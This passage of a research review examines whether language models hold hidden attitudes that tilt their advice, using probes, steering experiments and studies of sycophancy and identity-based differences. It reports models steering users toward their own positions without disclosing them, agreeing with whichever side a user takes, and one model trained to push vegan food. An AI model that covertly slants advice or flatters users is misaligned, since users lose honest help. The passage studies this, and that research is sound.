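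Tone can mislead a probe just as easily. Tam's Instruct model wrote balanced text, but its average score was 0.17, on the Republican side. About two-thirds of that was a constant that reflected the average congressional tweet. Most of the net contribution from individual features came from a single feature. The tweets that activated it most strongly shared a format of numbered points, cited sources and formal language, but no common topic. Eighteen of them were by Republicans and two by Democrats, so the probe scored a formal style as slightly Republican. A city-living probe trained on planners' reports and homeowners' forum posts might likewise score any formal answer as pro-city.

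Finally, an attitude found inside a model may belong to the user or to a character the model is playing. Kim and colleagues' probes tracked the politician the model was imitating, so they gave both liberal and conservative readings for the same model.

### Building a probe for city living, diet or parenting

No published direction seems to exist for attitudes to dense, walkable living or to eating meat. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (Asghari and Nenno, 2025) comes close to providing one for parenting. It studies two ideas from the linguist George Lakoff: the "strict father", who maintains discipline, and the "nurturing parent", who guides and protects. Lakoff argues that people's views of the family shape their politics because they think of the nation as a family.

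Asghari and Nenno collected about 39 short texts for each idea, mostly stories written by language models, and a similar number of other texts for comparison. They fitted probes to layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, each using only a few of the layer's 4,096 numbers. With five numbers, the probes scored 0.94 for strict fathers and 0.88 for nurturing parents on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. With one number, they still scored 0.81 and 0.88.

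These figures rest on roughly eight held-out texts per group, and the researchers warn that the probe may have relied on shortcuts. They had removed the words "strict" and "nurturing", but every strict-father text still contained "father", and "discipline" appeared 22 times. The comparison texts were about other subjects, such as humanity's mastery of nature, so a probe could have done well just by detecting that a story was about a family. A better test would have been whether it could distinguish strict parents from nurturing ones.

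A stronger design would begin with pairs of sentences that share a topic and nearly all their words. For city living, a pair might be "After a year in the flat we walk everywhere, and we'd hate to go back to driving" and "After a year in the flat we walk everywhere, and we'd love to go back to driving." For parenting, a father whose son refuses to wear a coat could insist on it in one version and let the boy find out that it is cold in the other. The researcher subtracts one version's activations from the other's in each pair, then averages the differences to get a candidate direction.

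The differences from each pair should point in roughly the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering along the average difference worked more reliably when the individual differences were closer to it in direction. If the differences for pairs about zoning and pairs about cars point in different directions, the model may have two narrow attitudes instead of one worldview feature. A direct check would be to fit the probe to pairs about housing and test it on pairs about cars, yards and zoning.

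Separating the attitude from general left-right leaning takes examples in which the two come apart. People can hold each of these views for reasons associated with either side:

| Attitude | A left-leaning reason | A right-leaning reason |
|---|---|---|
| For dense, walkable areas | Fewer car journeys mean lower emissions | Owners should be free to build flats on their land |
| For suburban houses | Working families deserve gardens too | A home of its own makes a family self-reliant |
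| Against eating meat | Livestock farming harms the climate | People have a religious duty to care for animals |
| For eating meat | Small farmers need the income | The state should not tell people what to eat |
| For strict parenting | Firm rules protect children from advertisers | Children should learn to respect authority |
| For giving children freedom | Children have rights of their own | Children learn self-reliance without officials interfering |

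The researcher could train the probe only on the combinations that people expect, with left-leaning arguments for flats and right-leaning arguments for houses, and then test it on the opposite combinations. A probe that had learned only to tell left from right would get nearly all of these wrong, while one that had learned the attitude to housing would get most of them right.

For a geometric check, let **v** be the candidate direction and **u** a general left-right direction found from texts that never mention housing, both of length one. The part of **v** perpendicular to **u** is **v** − (**v·u**)**u**. If **v·u** is 0.6, this remainder has a length of 0.8, so most of the direction is left to test. If **v·u** is 0.95, the remainder has a length of only about 0.3, and the supposed attitude to housing is mostly ordinary politics. Hu and colleagues' results suggest removing several political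 directions, since economic and social attitudes can diverge.

Other controls check for the remaining shortcuts. The probe should beat a classifier that uses only the words, and a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. The probe's reading should stay the same when the researcher rewrites each sentence in a formal or casual style. To find out whose attitude the probe tracks, the researcher can attribute the same view to the user, the user's mother-in-law and a character in a story, and compare the readings.

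A researcher could also test a probe on a model with a known leaning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a model to push vegan food. In one training example, a user planning an anniversary party with prime rib and a cheese station gets an all-plant menu and a lecture on animal suffering. The evaluation then asks for a simple chicken recipe. A good diet probe should give clearly different readings for this model and the original as each starts to answer the chicken request. The researcher would have to check that the probe still works in the altered model, the step missing from Tam's comparison.

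It would make sense to read the probe while a model prepares to advise couples who have not said what they prefer only after these checks. If the probe's readings predicted both the model's forced choices and which way its advice leaned, across many couples and with the facts balanced, the direction would be a good candidate for a latent attitude that biases the answers. Steering experiments would still be needed to confirm that the direction affects the recommendation.

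## Changing internal representations to see whether answers move

A probe for attitudes to city living might pass every check and predict which way a model's housing advice leans, even if the direction it reads plays no part in producing that advice, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. To test whether the direction affects the advice, a researcher has to steer the model, changing its activations along that direction and checking whether the advice changes.

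### The experiment and its controls

Steering adds a multiple of a direction **d** to the activations **h** at one layer:

**h′** = **h** + α**d**

The number α is the dose. A positive dose might push towards city living and a negative one towards the suburbs. The researcher collects many replies at each dose. If an attitude to city living really did affect the advice, the results might look like these imaginary ones:

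| Change to the activations | Replies recommending the flat, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Large push towards the suburbs | 31 |
| Small push towards the suburbs | 47 |
| Small push towards the city | 74 |
| Large push towards the city | 88 |
| Three random pushes, each as large as the large ones above | 60, 64 and 61 |
| Direction removed | 51 |

The count rises with pushes in one direction, falls with pushes in the other, and changes more with larger pushes. A pattern this consistent across several strengths is unlikely to be an accident. Testing only one strength is much less informative, because that push may be too weak to have an effect or strong enough to ruin the writing.

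The random pushes show how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the model. A disturbed model might favour the flat only because the couple mentioned it first. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, measured how different pushes changed two models' scores for the next piece of text. In all ten comparisons, the scores after a random push were further from the steered scores than the untouched model's scores were. Random pushes therefore had some effect, since otherwise the two distances would have been equal. The test needs more than one random push, because a single one might happen to point partly towards the city.

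Removing the direction tests whether it was already influencing the model's answers. If **d** has a length of one, the researcher replaces **h** with **h** − (**h·d**)**d**, which sets the reading along the direction to zero. In the table, this lowers the count from 62 to 51, so the direction seems to account for most of the model's lean towards the flat. If the count had stayed at 62, the direction might have had no influence, or other directions might have carried the same information.

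But zero isn't always the neutral point. If the reading along **d** is 3 for every housing question, including evenly balanced ones, removing **d** pushes the model towards the suburbs. Setting the reading to its average instead avoids this problem.

Goyal and Daumé argue that steering should not change general abilities such as fluent writing, behaviours closely related to the target, or those same related behaviours when the prompts change. A model steered on city living should still calculate a mortgage payment correctly and follow a couple's stated preference, even when the couple writes in an unusual style.

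### An early test on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure such effects on social attitudes. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a model since replaced, along 29 features that a sparse autoencoder had found. It tried steering strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Outside that range, its scores dropped sharply for all 29 features.

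Within the usable range, many features worked as their labels suggested. Raising a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance increased the model's anti-abortion choices by 50%, and raising one labelled as left-wing ideology reduced them by 47%. But the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration choices by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature did not seem to be active in text about immigration, so nobody could have predicted its effect on immigration choices from its label.

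Labels were also an unreliable guide to the effects of features related to neutrality. A feature labelled "political neutrality and independence" raised anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50%, an even split, but it also raised anti-immigration choices by 24%. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. But a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias across nine categories without lowering accuracy.

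Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the text in which the feature is active, which may not match its effect on an answer. For example, a feature that is active on text about bike lanes could make housing advice more favourable to cities, less favourable or just longer. Anthropic also applied the push while the model was processing the question, so some answers may have changed because the model interpreted the question differently.

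### Trying a political direction on other tasks

Kim and colleagues had used their direction for lawmakers' ideology to change the slant of short political statements. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested whether the same kind of direction affects other tasks, including some that don't ask the model for an opinion. Zhang used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and shifted the activations of between 8 and 96 attention heads at once, scaling each shift to how much that head's activations normally vary. The seven strengths tested ranged from −30, the most liberal, to 30, the most conservative.

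For one task, the models judged the slant of 240 one-sentence policy statements that GPT-4o-mini had written in the names of 40 lawmakers. Llama 2 labelled most of the statements conservative when Zhang pushed it far to the left, and most of them liberal after a push far to the right. The model seemed to judge slant relative to its own shifted position. The correlation between how far left or right Zhang pushed the model and its average label ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 in magnitude, depending on the number of attention heads changed.

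Qwen moved the same way as Llama 2 in four of five settings. Llama 3.1 moved the opposite way in four of five, calling more statements liberal as it was pushed to the left. Each correlation measures how steadily the labels moved, not how far. Because each comes from only seven averages, one for each dose, a weak value such as Qwen's 0.35 could easily be due to chance.

If attitudes to housing work the way political attitudes do in Llama 2, a model pushed strongly towards favouring cities might tell the couple that a fair magazine article about suburbs is biased in the suburbs' favour. The same push may not have the same effect in another model.

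Simulated voting was much harder to steer. Zhang asked the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When answering as a liberal, the models overwhelmingly chose Biden however strongly they were steered. When answering as a conservative, Llama 3.1 shifted in the expected direction and Qwen hardly changed. Steering Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often.

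One explanation is that votes depend on things the direction doesn't capture, such as what the model has learned about each candidate. In a master's thesis with the same title, Zhang (2026) adds that an instruction to answer "as a liberal" may fix the model's internal state too firmly for the push to change it. The answers may also stay the same because they are correct, since how a self-described liberal would vote is nearly a factual question.

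If "we're city people" determines a model's advice in a similar way, steering would change little for couples who say this. A model's own attitude would then matter most for couples who haven't said what they want. Pradhan and colleagues' steering results depended on the kind of help the user wanted, which also suggests that the request matters.

Zhang's last task, which only Llama 2 attempted, was to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. GPT-5 rated more of the rewrites as left-leaning after a push to the left and more as right-leaning after a push to the right. A statement about transgender students and privacy gained a reference to "systemic oppression" after the leftward push and became incoherent partway through after the rightward one. Zhang's prompt supplied the opening words "Here's a neutral version of the text", so even the slanted rewrites were presented as neutral.

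### Where to move, after a partisan push

The steering experiment closest to the couple's question is in *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam shifted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations along the partisan direction at layer 18, early enough for the remaining layers to respond. The shifts were 15% to 30% as large as the activations, and most of the 150 test prompts concerned disputed policies.

Some answers reversed. The model wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, would be "more equitable and effective" after a leftward push, but called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward one. Other answers kept the same position but changed their sources or tone. The model also attributed made-up statements to real politicians and commentators, usually ones whose politics matched the push. If steering towards city living had the same side effect, the couple might receive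 an invented study attributed to a real planning institute.

Removing the direction worked unevenly. The model's description of Senator Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but its completion on Medicare for All still sounded conservative and its completion on repealing Obamacare still sounded left-leaning. Tam suggests that partisanship may take up more than one direction, or that later layers may restore the direction after it is removed at layer 18. So a researcher who removed one "city living" direction could not assume that the advice had become neutral.

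Tam also tried five questions that weren't explicitly political, including one about the best places in the United States to move to. After the leftward push, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, citing music, food trucks and technology jobs. After the rightward push, it listed Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa as the most affordable cities. The push changed the criterion as well as the cities. A reader who wanted live music or cheap housing could find the matching list sensible, so neither list would look political.

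It is hard to tell how reliable this effect is, because Tam gives example answers without saying how often they occurred, and reports no random pushes of the same size. Tam describes the answers about cars as unaffected, but the leftward answer recommended a Honda CR-V, while the rightward one began with electric and hybrid cars, including a Tesla and a Prius. This difference is the reverse of the usual stereotype and may be ordinary variation between replies, which could also explain part of the difference between the city lists.

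Several of the steered answers also read like passages from web pages or podcast listings instead of replies to a user. Steering may have partly stopped the model from acting as an assistant, and the same direction might have less effect in a normal conversation. Tam's example is a good reason to test housing advice with the full set of controls.

### Emotions and German voter advice

Directions with no obvious political content can also change political answers. Researchers have found *emotion vectors* in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are directions that encode concepts such as joy or fear and influence behaviour. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues looked for these vectors in two open models and found that they again separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

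In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models along such directions while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that calculates how closely a person's views on policy statements match the parties' official positions. *Large Means Left* (2025) also uses the questionnaire to test models.

In Mistral 7B, steering towards positive emotions moved individual policy answers to the left, and steering towards negative emotions moved them to the right. But the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. There was little to measure in the other two models, because Qwen's answers were fixed on 89% of the statements and Gemma's on 95%.

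The ranking of parties may have stayed the same because it combines answers to many statements, so a few answers can change without reordering it. Housing advice could likewise become more negative about commuting or more positive about gardens without changing the final recommendation.

Hollbeck and colleagues also extracted a direction for moral reasoning, which separates following rules from weighing consequences. Shifting Mistral's internal representations along this direction changed its answers to moral dilemmas as expected, but the effect did not extend to either of their political tests.

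### One push, several changes

The main objection to steering experiments is *entanglement*, where a push aimed at one behaviour also changes others. This happens partly because directions can overlap. Suppose **d** is the direction for city living and **u** is another direction, both of length one. Adding α**d** changes the reading along **u** by α(**d·u**), so when **d·u** is 0.3, a push of 10 towards the city also raises the reading along **u** by 3. Perpendicular directions avoid this overlap, but later layers may still combine their effects.

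Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured the problem with five steering methods on three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models on harmful requests, hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported) and social bias, then tested them on 17 datasets covering a much wider range of behaviour. If *y* is a model's score on one dataset before steering, *y*′ is its score afterwards, and *n* is the number of datasets outside the steered area, then

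entanglement = √( Σ (*y*′ − *y*)² / *n* )

For example, if three unrelated scores change by 3, 4 and 0 points, the entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out.

Steering can also change a model's political views. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting text that a user had supplied, Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones, even though sticking to the supplied text favours neither side. Across their experiments, social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable to side effects, while scores on reasoning tests stayed largely stable. Testing only a steered model's reasoning would therefore miss many of the changes that matter for advice.

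Suppose pushing the model's internal representations towards city living also makes the model more agreeable. If most couples in the test say they are leaning towards the flat, the model will recommend flats more often, and the researcher may mistake sycophancy for a pro-city attitude. Matched prompts can separate these explanations here as well.

Siu and colleagues limited entanglement by discarding directions that changed answers to ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, the side effects often more than doubled. They also tried applying the push only when a prompt resembled the target topic. This generally gave a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects, but Llama still became more biased in one of the hallucination experiments. Narrower directions may also help. Hu and colleagues shifted models' political leanings with the separate directions they had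 found for economic, social and other attitudes.

Average scores can also hide which answers steering changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes reduced stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models. Steering a model towards the suburbs might likewise halve the number of replies recommending the flat because the model has stopped making recommendations or started writing about something else. Researchers should report how many replies choose the flat, the house and neither.

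### Many directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if a push had no side effects. For small pushes, the change in a model's output is roughly α**Jd**, where **J** is a table of numbers recording how strongly each output responds to each activation. If some other direction **n** has no effect on the output, then **Jn** = 0 and

**J**(**d** + **n**) = **Jd** + **Jn** = **Jd**

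Adding any multiple of **n** to the steering direction leaves its effect unchanged, so infinitely many directions have the same effect. The output alone is therefore not enough to determine which of them the model normally uses.

For example, suppose a very small model has three activations. Its score for recommending the flat is twice the first activation plus the second, and the third has no effect, so **J** is (2, 1, 0). Adding (1, 0, 0) to the activations raises the score by 2, and so does adding (0, 2, 0). These directions are perpendicular, but a researcher who saw only the recommendations could not tell them apart. The first activation might track an attitude to cities, while the second might track a habit of recommending whichever home the couple mentioned first.

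Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. They found a steering direction for each trait and added random directions perpendicular to it. Classifier ratings of the resulting text differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. They also compared steering directions from two extraction methods. Most pointed in very different directions, and some in partly opposite ones, but the text they produced received similar ratings.

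The experiments are less decisive than the mathematics. Steering in two directions can produce similar ratings because neither changed the trait much, so the comparison is most informative where steering clearly worked. The supposedly equivalent directions also produced different outputs, although the classifiers detected no difference in politeness or formality. Adding a perpendicular direction as large as the steering direction changed the model's scores for the next piece of text 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had. The mathematics also assumes that directions with no effect exist, and Venkatesh and Kurapath did not confirm that the inactive directions they estimated had no effect.

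Their objection still limits what a successful steering experiment proves. If steering along a direction makes the model recommend flats more often, the recommendation is sensitive to that change. This does not show that the direction is the model's own attitude to city living, or that the attitude causes the lean in ordinary answers. The evidence for both claims is stronger if probe readings also predict that lean and removing the direction reduces it.

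A researcher can also copy activations from one real prompt into another, as Sun and colleagues did with "black" and "white". This avoids pushing the model into a state that no message would produce.

### When a model infers something but barely uses it

Models also represent things about the people they talk to, and here too a strong response to steering can be a poor predictor of ordinary behaviour. In experiments posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher steered three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B) towards treating the user as having higher socioeconomic status. The models' salary recommendations rose by 141%, which would turn a recommendation of $60,000 into one of about $145,000.

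The same researcher then tested three far more capable models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Outsiders cannot steer these models, so the researcher varied the conversation instead. One imaginary user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. Both asked the same question about salary, and the researcher asked the model to guess their incomes only afterwards.

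Gemini guessed an income of $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second. But it had advised the first to expect around $147,500 and the second around $145,000, a difference of about 2%. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT declined to guess an income but named Aspen and boarding school as clues.

Other questions gave similar results. When the models invented characters, they gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for budgeting help, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both.

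Book and holiday recommendations varied with how the request was written. A cheerful request with an emoji was more likely to bring romance novels, and a blunt one to bring science fiction and thrillers. The models told travellers more about safety and wellness when their messages seemed feminine, and more about surfing and nightlife when their messages seemed masculine, even when the destinations were similar. The models may have responded to tone instead of an inferred gender, since someone who writes cheerfully may want a cheerful book.

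The researcher guesses that post-training leaves such associations in place but limits when they affect an answer. Such a limit would be an *output policy*, a learned pattern that determines how much of an internal judgement shows in a given kind of answer. Using someone's background to set a salary looks like discrimination, while using it to pick a novel looks like personalisation. A model might treat housing advice like a holiday recommendation and respond to the couple's pickup truck, or treat it like salary advice and ignore the truck.

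The 141% and 2% figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that the more capable models are seventy times fairer. Steering forced the small models into a particular state, which may be a far stronger change than any real message causes, while the larger models only had the conversations to infer from. A fair comparison would give the same two conversations to both groups. Gemini may also have inferred the users' incomes only when the researcher asked, in which case it had no estimate to ignore when it gave the salary advice.

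### Why two studies of user identity disagree

For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other details were on record. After each conversation, they added a new question about medical care, the law, government benefits, salaries or a politically charged fact. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 3 32B then answered every combination of conversation and question. The wording of each question stayed the same, so any difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

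Both models' answers varied with the user's identity in all five areas. Llama 3's answers for Black and white users differed detectably on nearly half of the medical questions. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the rules were the same for both. They were also more likely to give older people conservative answers to factual questions.

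The two studies found roughly similar results on salaries. The largest average gap Kearney and colleagues found between groups was just over $400, even less than the $2,500 gap between Gemini's two users. Their results on medicine differed. The forum researcher asked about chest symptoms under at least six names, and all 40 replies took the symptoms seriously.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Kearney and colleagues selected the medical and legal questions that each model was most uncertain about, where a slight influence can change the answer. Questions about chest symptoms are nearly the opposite, because almost any competent adviser would recommend an examination no matter who asked.

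They also measured answers much more finely, recording the probability of "yes" and "no", so they could detect a fall from 62% to 60% that nobody would notice in a handful of replies. With thousands of conversations, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so a model that is "sensitive" to identity on half of the questions may give few people different advice. The forum test, by contrast, could have missed real differences. None of its forty replies was dismissive, but that is still compatible with a true dismissal rate of about 7%. With only a few replies for each name, it could have missed even larger differences between names.

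The clues also differed, since a name reveals much less than a whole conversation, in which people may discuss their values or state their religion. The forum researcher also tested newer models from companies that put a lot of work into post-training, which may have reduced the effect. Only an experiment that gave both sets of models the same conversations and questions could show how much each difference matters.

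Kearney and colleagues cite earlier work that found no significant difference between the places to live recommended for prompts in African American English and in standardised American English. That result covers only dialect, and a conversation can contain other clues, such as a cargo bike or a church. An auditor looking for the influence of these other clues should choose couples for whom the flat and the house are almost equally good, since a small influence is most likely to change the recommendation for them.

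## When a model's own position enters its advice

When the flat and the house are almost equally good, the recommendation may depend on which home the couple say they prefer, which one the model itself would pick, or both. Pradhan and colleagues at Amazon measured these two influences separately in the published experiment closest to the couple's question. They recorded which side a model picked when it had to choose, then checked whether its help to users leaned the same way.

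### One question, four requests

The study used 220 questions on which people disagree. Fifty each were about public policy (such as whether to replace means-tested welfare with a universal basic income), moral dilemmas, social conventions (such as whether an adults-only wedding is acceptable), and software engineering. The other 20 were about how far people should rely on AI, such as whether to trust it over a confident friend. Each question had two opposing answers of similar length and tone.

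Three of the six models were closed: GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The other three were open, so the researchers could also study their activations: Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model received every question in four "framings", which here just means kinds of request:

- In the *forced choice*, the model picked one of the two answers.
- In *advocacy*, it had to write the strongest good-faith argument for one answer, in the first person.
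- In the *hypothetical*, the user said that someone had asked them the question, that they were leaning towards one answer and that they wanted help thinking it through.
- In *advice*, the user faced the decision themselves. For example, their plane had just landed and they were deciding whether to stand up. They again stated a leaning and asked for help.

The couple are asking for advice. The question would be hypothetical if a friend had asked them whether families with toddlers should choose flats or houses.

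The researchers collected three replies for each side of each question in the last three framings. Every request started a new conversation, so a model's forced choice could not influence its later replies.

Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each reply from −4 (strong support for one answer) to +4 (strong support for the other). The researchers averaged the two scores, which were within a point of each other for 97.7% of replies. The judges could still both be making the same mistake, and nobody compared their scores with human ratings. The paper's main text says the judges read the original prompt, but its appendix says they did not. If they did, knowing which side the user favoured could have influenced their scores.

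### Own influence and ask influence

Pradhan and colleagues then changed the signs where necessary, so that a positive score always meant support for the side the model had picked in the forced choice. Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b* the score when the user leans against it. Then

own influence = (*a* + *b*) / 2

ask influence = (*a* − *b*) / 2

*Own influence* is how far the answers lean towards the model's position, whatever the user thinks, and *ask influence* is how far they shift with the user's view.

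One question was whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much they pay in rent. In the forced choice, Claude picked "acceptable". In the hypothetical, its reply scored +1.5 when the user agreed with that pick and +2.0 when the user disagreed. Own influence is therefore (1.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.75, and ask influence is (1.5 − 2.0) / 2 = −0.25. Claude leaned moderately towards its own pick both times, and slightly more when the user disagreed. Each score here comes from a single reply, while the reported results average several replies for each side.

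If we ignore signs, the two influences always add up to the larger of the two scores, so their sum cannot exceed 4. A model that fully backs whatever the user prefers has an ask influence of 4 and an own influence of 0. Pradhan and colleagues call this pattern *compliance*. A model that always fully backs its own side has the reverse, which they call *conviction*. A model that stays neutral scores 0 on both.

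Suppose a model picks the flat. It makes an enthusiastic case for the flat (+3) to a couple leaning that way, and a lukewarm case for the house (−1) to a couple leaning towards the house. Its own influence is 1 and its ask influence is 2. Both couples hear support for the home they already preferred, but the model's pick affects how strong that support is.

### Following, overriding and abstaining

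When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so at almost full strength, whichever side it was. Ask influence averaged 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. AI companies use similar requests to test for political one-sidedness, so a model can pass those tests and still favor one side when it gives advice.

In the hypothetical, every model followed the user less closely. These are the results for public policy:

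| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Adding and subtracting the two influences gives the average score for each group of users. Ministral averaged +3.34 when users shared its position and −2.74 when they did not, so it supported both groups almost equally. Qwen and GPT behaved similarly.

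Grok averaged +2.93 with users who agreed with it and +0.11, close to neutral, with users who disagreed. Pradhan and colleagues describe it as overriding the user, and on some questions it did. All six of its replies about cancelling student debt began with "No", whichever side the user favoured. But Grok nearly always reached a verdict, so its near-neutral average must combine questions on which it contradicted the user with others on which it agreed with them.

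Claude and Muse usually reached no verdict in their replies, and their results look almost identical. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on only 4%. Muse's strong positions hardly affected its replies, so an auditor who read only the replies would have missed this difference.

When the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the models followed users less because more was at stake. But they used only one wording for each framing, so the wording itself might explain the change.

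A prompt's wording can greatly affect how often a model agrees with users. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested whether Llama 3 8B would agree with users who took opposite sides. On seven topics, including city versus country, it tended to agree with both. The rate of agreement on such topics was 93% when the prompt described the model as a friend having a casual conversation and 5% when the prompt was neutral.

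In Pradhan and colleagues' study, all the models leaned most towards their own side on moral questions and least on public policy. Pradhan and colleagues write that every model leaned more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy, but this cannot be true of Grok. Its influence on policy was 1.52 and the maximum is 4, so the ratio could be at most 2.6. The claim might hold for the average of the six models, which was 0.44 on policy.

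### When the model's side is safer or required by law

Some of this influence may reflect good reasons rather than contested values. Pradhan and colleagues adapted their moral dilemmas from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which built its scenarios around ten rules, including "Do not break the law". In one scenario, an employer is using banned pesticides, and the choice is between exposing this and staying silent.

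One of the adapted dilemmas was whether an executive should secretly use a competitor's confidential information. Claude argued against it as strongly as the scale allowed, whichever side the user took, and noted that it was probably illegal. The question about standing up after landing is similar, because the seatbelt sign is still on while the plane taxis. An adviser with no particular views on executives or air travel might give the same answers.

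The engineering questions involve expertise in the same way. Qwen told users on both sides that a small team should normally let a cloud company manage its servers instead of running Kubernetes, a more complicated system. It cited common industry practice, which may simply be correct.

Own influence counts all of these as the model's position, so it is a broader measure than tilt. If a model advises every couple against buying a house on a flood plain, its own influence will be high, but that isn't evidence of a pro-city attitude. A question about whether to ask a friend what they pay in rent is a better test, because the answer depends on little besides custom and taste. The researchers could have had specialists and ordinary people rate how evenly balanced each question was, then reported own influence separately for the most balanced ones.

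### How often models say they have a view

A model that leans towards its own side could at least tell the user that it has one. To find out how often models do this, Pradhan and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol classify the replies. The classifiers first read each prompt and reply and recorded whether the reply one-sidedly criticised or praised either answer. In a separate step, without seeing which side the user favoured, they recorded whether the reply stated a view as the model's own. A label counted only if both classifiers gave it.

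| Model | Hypothetical replies stating a view | Advice replies stating a view | Hypothetical replies critical of the user's position | Critical replies stating a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29% | 50% | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 18% | 27% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 14% | 29% | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | 4% | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1% | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 1% | 19% | 0% |
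| All six | 8% | 15% | 31% | 15% |

Across the six models, 85% of the hypothetical replies that criticised the user's position did not state the model's own view (last column). Because 31% of hypothetical replies were critical, about a quarter of all hypothetical replies criticised the user's position without stating a view. Across all replies, models stated a view about twice as often in advice as in the hypothetical, but still in only 15% of advice replies.

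Models criticised the user's position more often when the user disagreed with the model's pick in a forced choice (46% of replies) than when the user agreed (16%). They also one-sidedly praised the position opposite the user's more often when the user disagreed (36%) than when the user agreed (4%). A habit of challenging every user, such as Claude's frequent offers to "pressure-test" a view, cannot explain these gaps, because it would affect both groups equally.

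The definition of disclosure is narrow, however. Grok's answer "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" makes its recommendation clear, but it counts as undisclosed because Grok presents it as a fact instead of as its own view. If a reply counts as disclosed when either classifier finds a stated view, the share of Grok's critical replies that disclose one rises from 1% to 11%. The paper also labels Claude's rent replies "covert", although its reply to the user who disagreed includes the words "My tentative take".

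Pradhan and colleagues argue that the classifiers are reliable because they found a stated view in 99% of advocacy replies. But the advocacy prompt instructed models to write in the first person, as someone who genuinely held the view. The result therefore shows that the classifiers detect explicit opinions, but not whether they detect subtler ones. In about half of those replies, the stated view was the opposite of the model's own pick.

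A model's values can also affect the facts and estimates in its answer without the model telling the user. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) calls this separate problem covert value leakage.

### What the probe detects

Pradhan and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations of the three open models, whether a model would agree with the user. Each prompt in the hypothetical, advice and advocacy framings contains one of the two answers to a question, and the probe had to predict whether the model had picked that answer in the forced choice. Every question appeared once with each answer, so the probe could not make this prediction from the topic alone. They tested each probe only on questions it had not been trained on.

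In Ministral, the probe was right 88% of the time on policy questions, against a baseline of 53%. Ministral had followed users' political leanings more closely than any other model, so its replies revealed little about its own picks. Its activations nevertheless contained information about those picks before it began to reply.

Probes trained on one framing also worked on the others, and their directions were similar across framings. Probes trained on some domains also worked on new ones, but their directions differed between domains. A model may therefore represent agreement about weddings and agreement about software in partly different ways.

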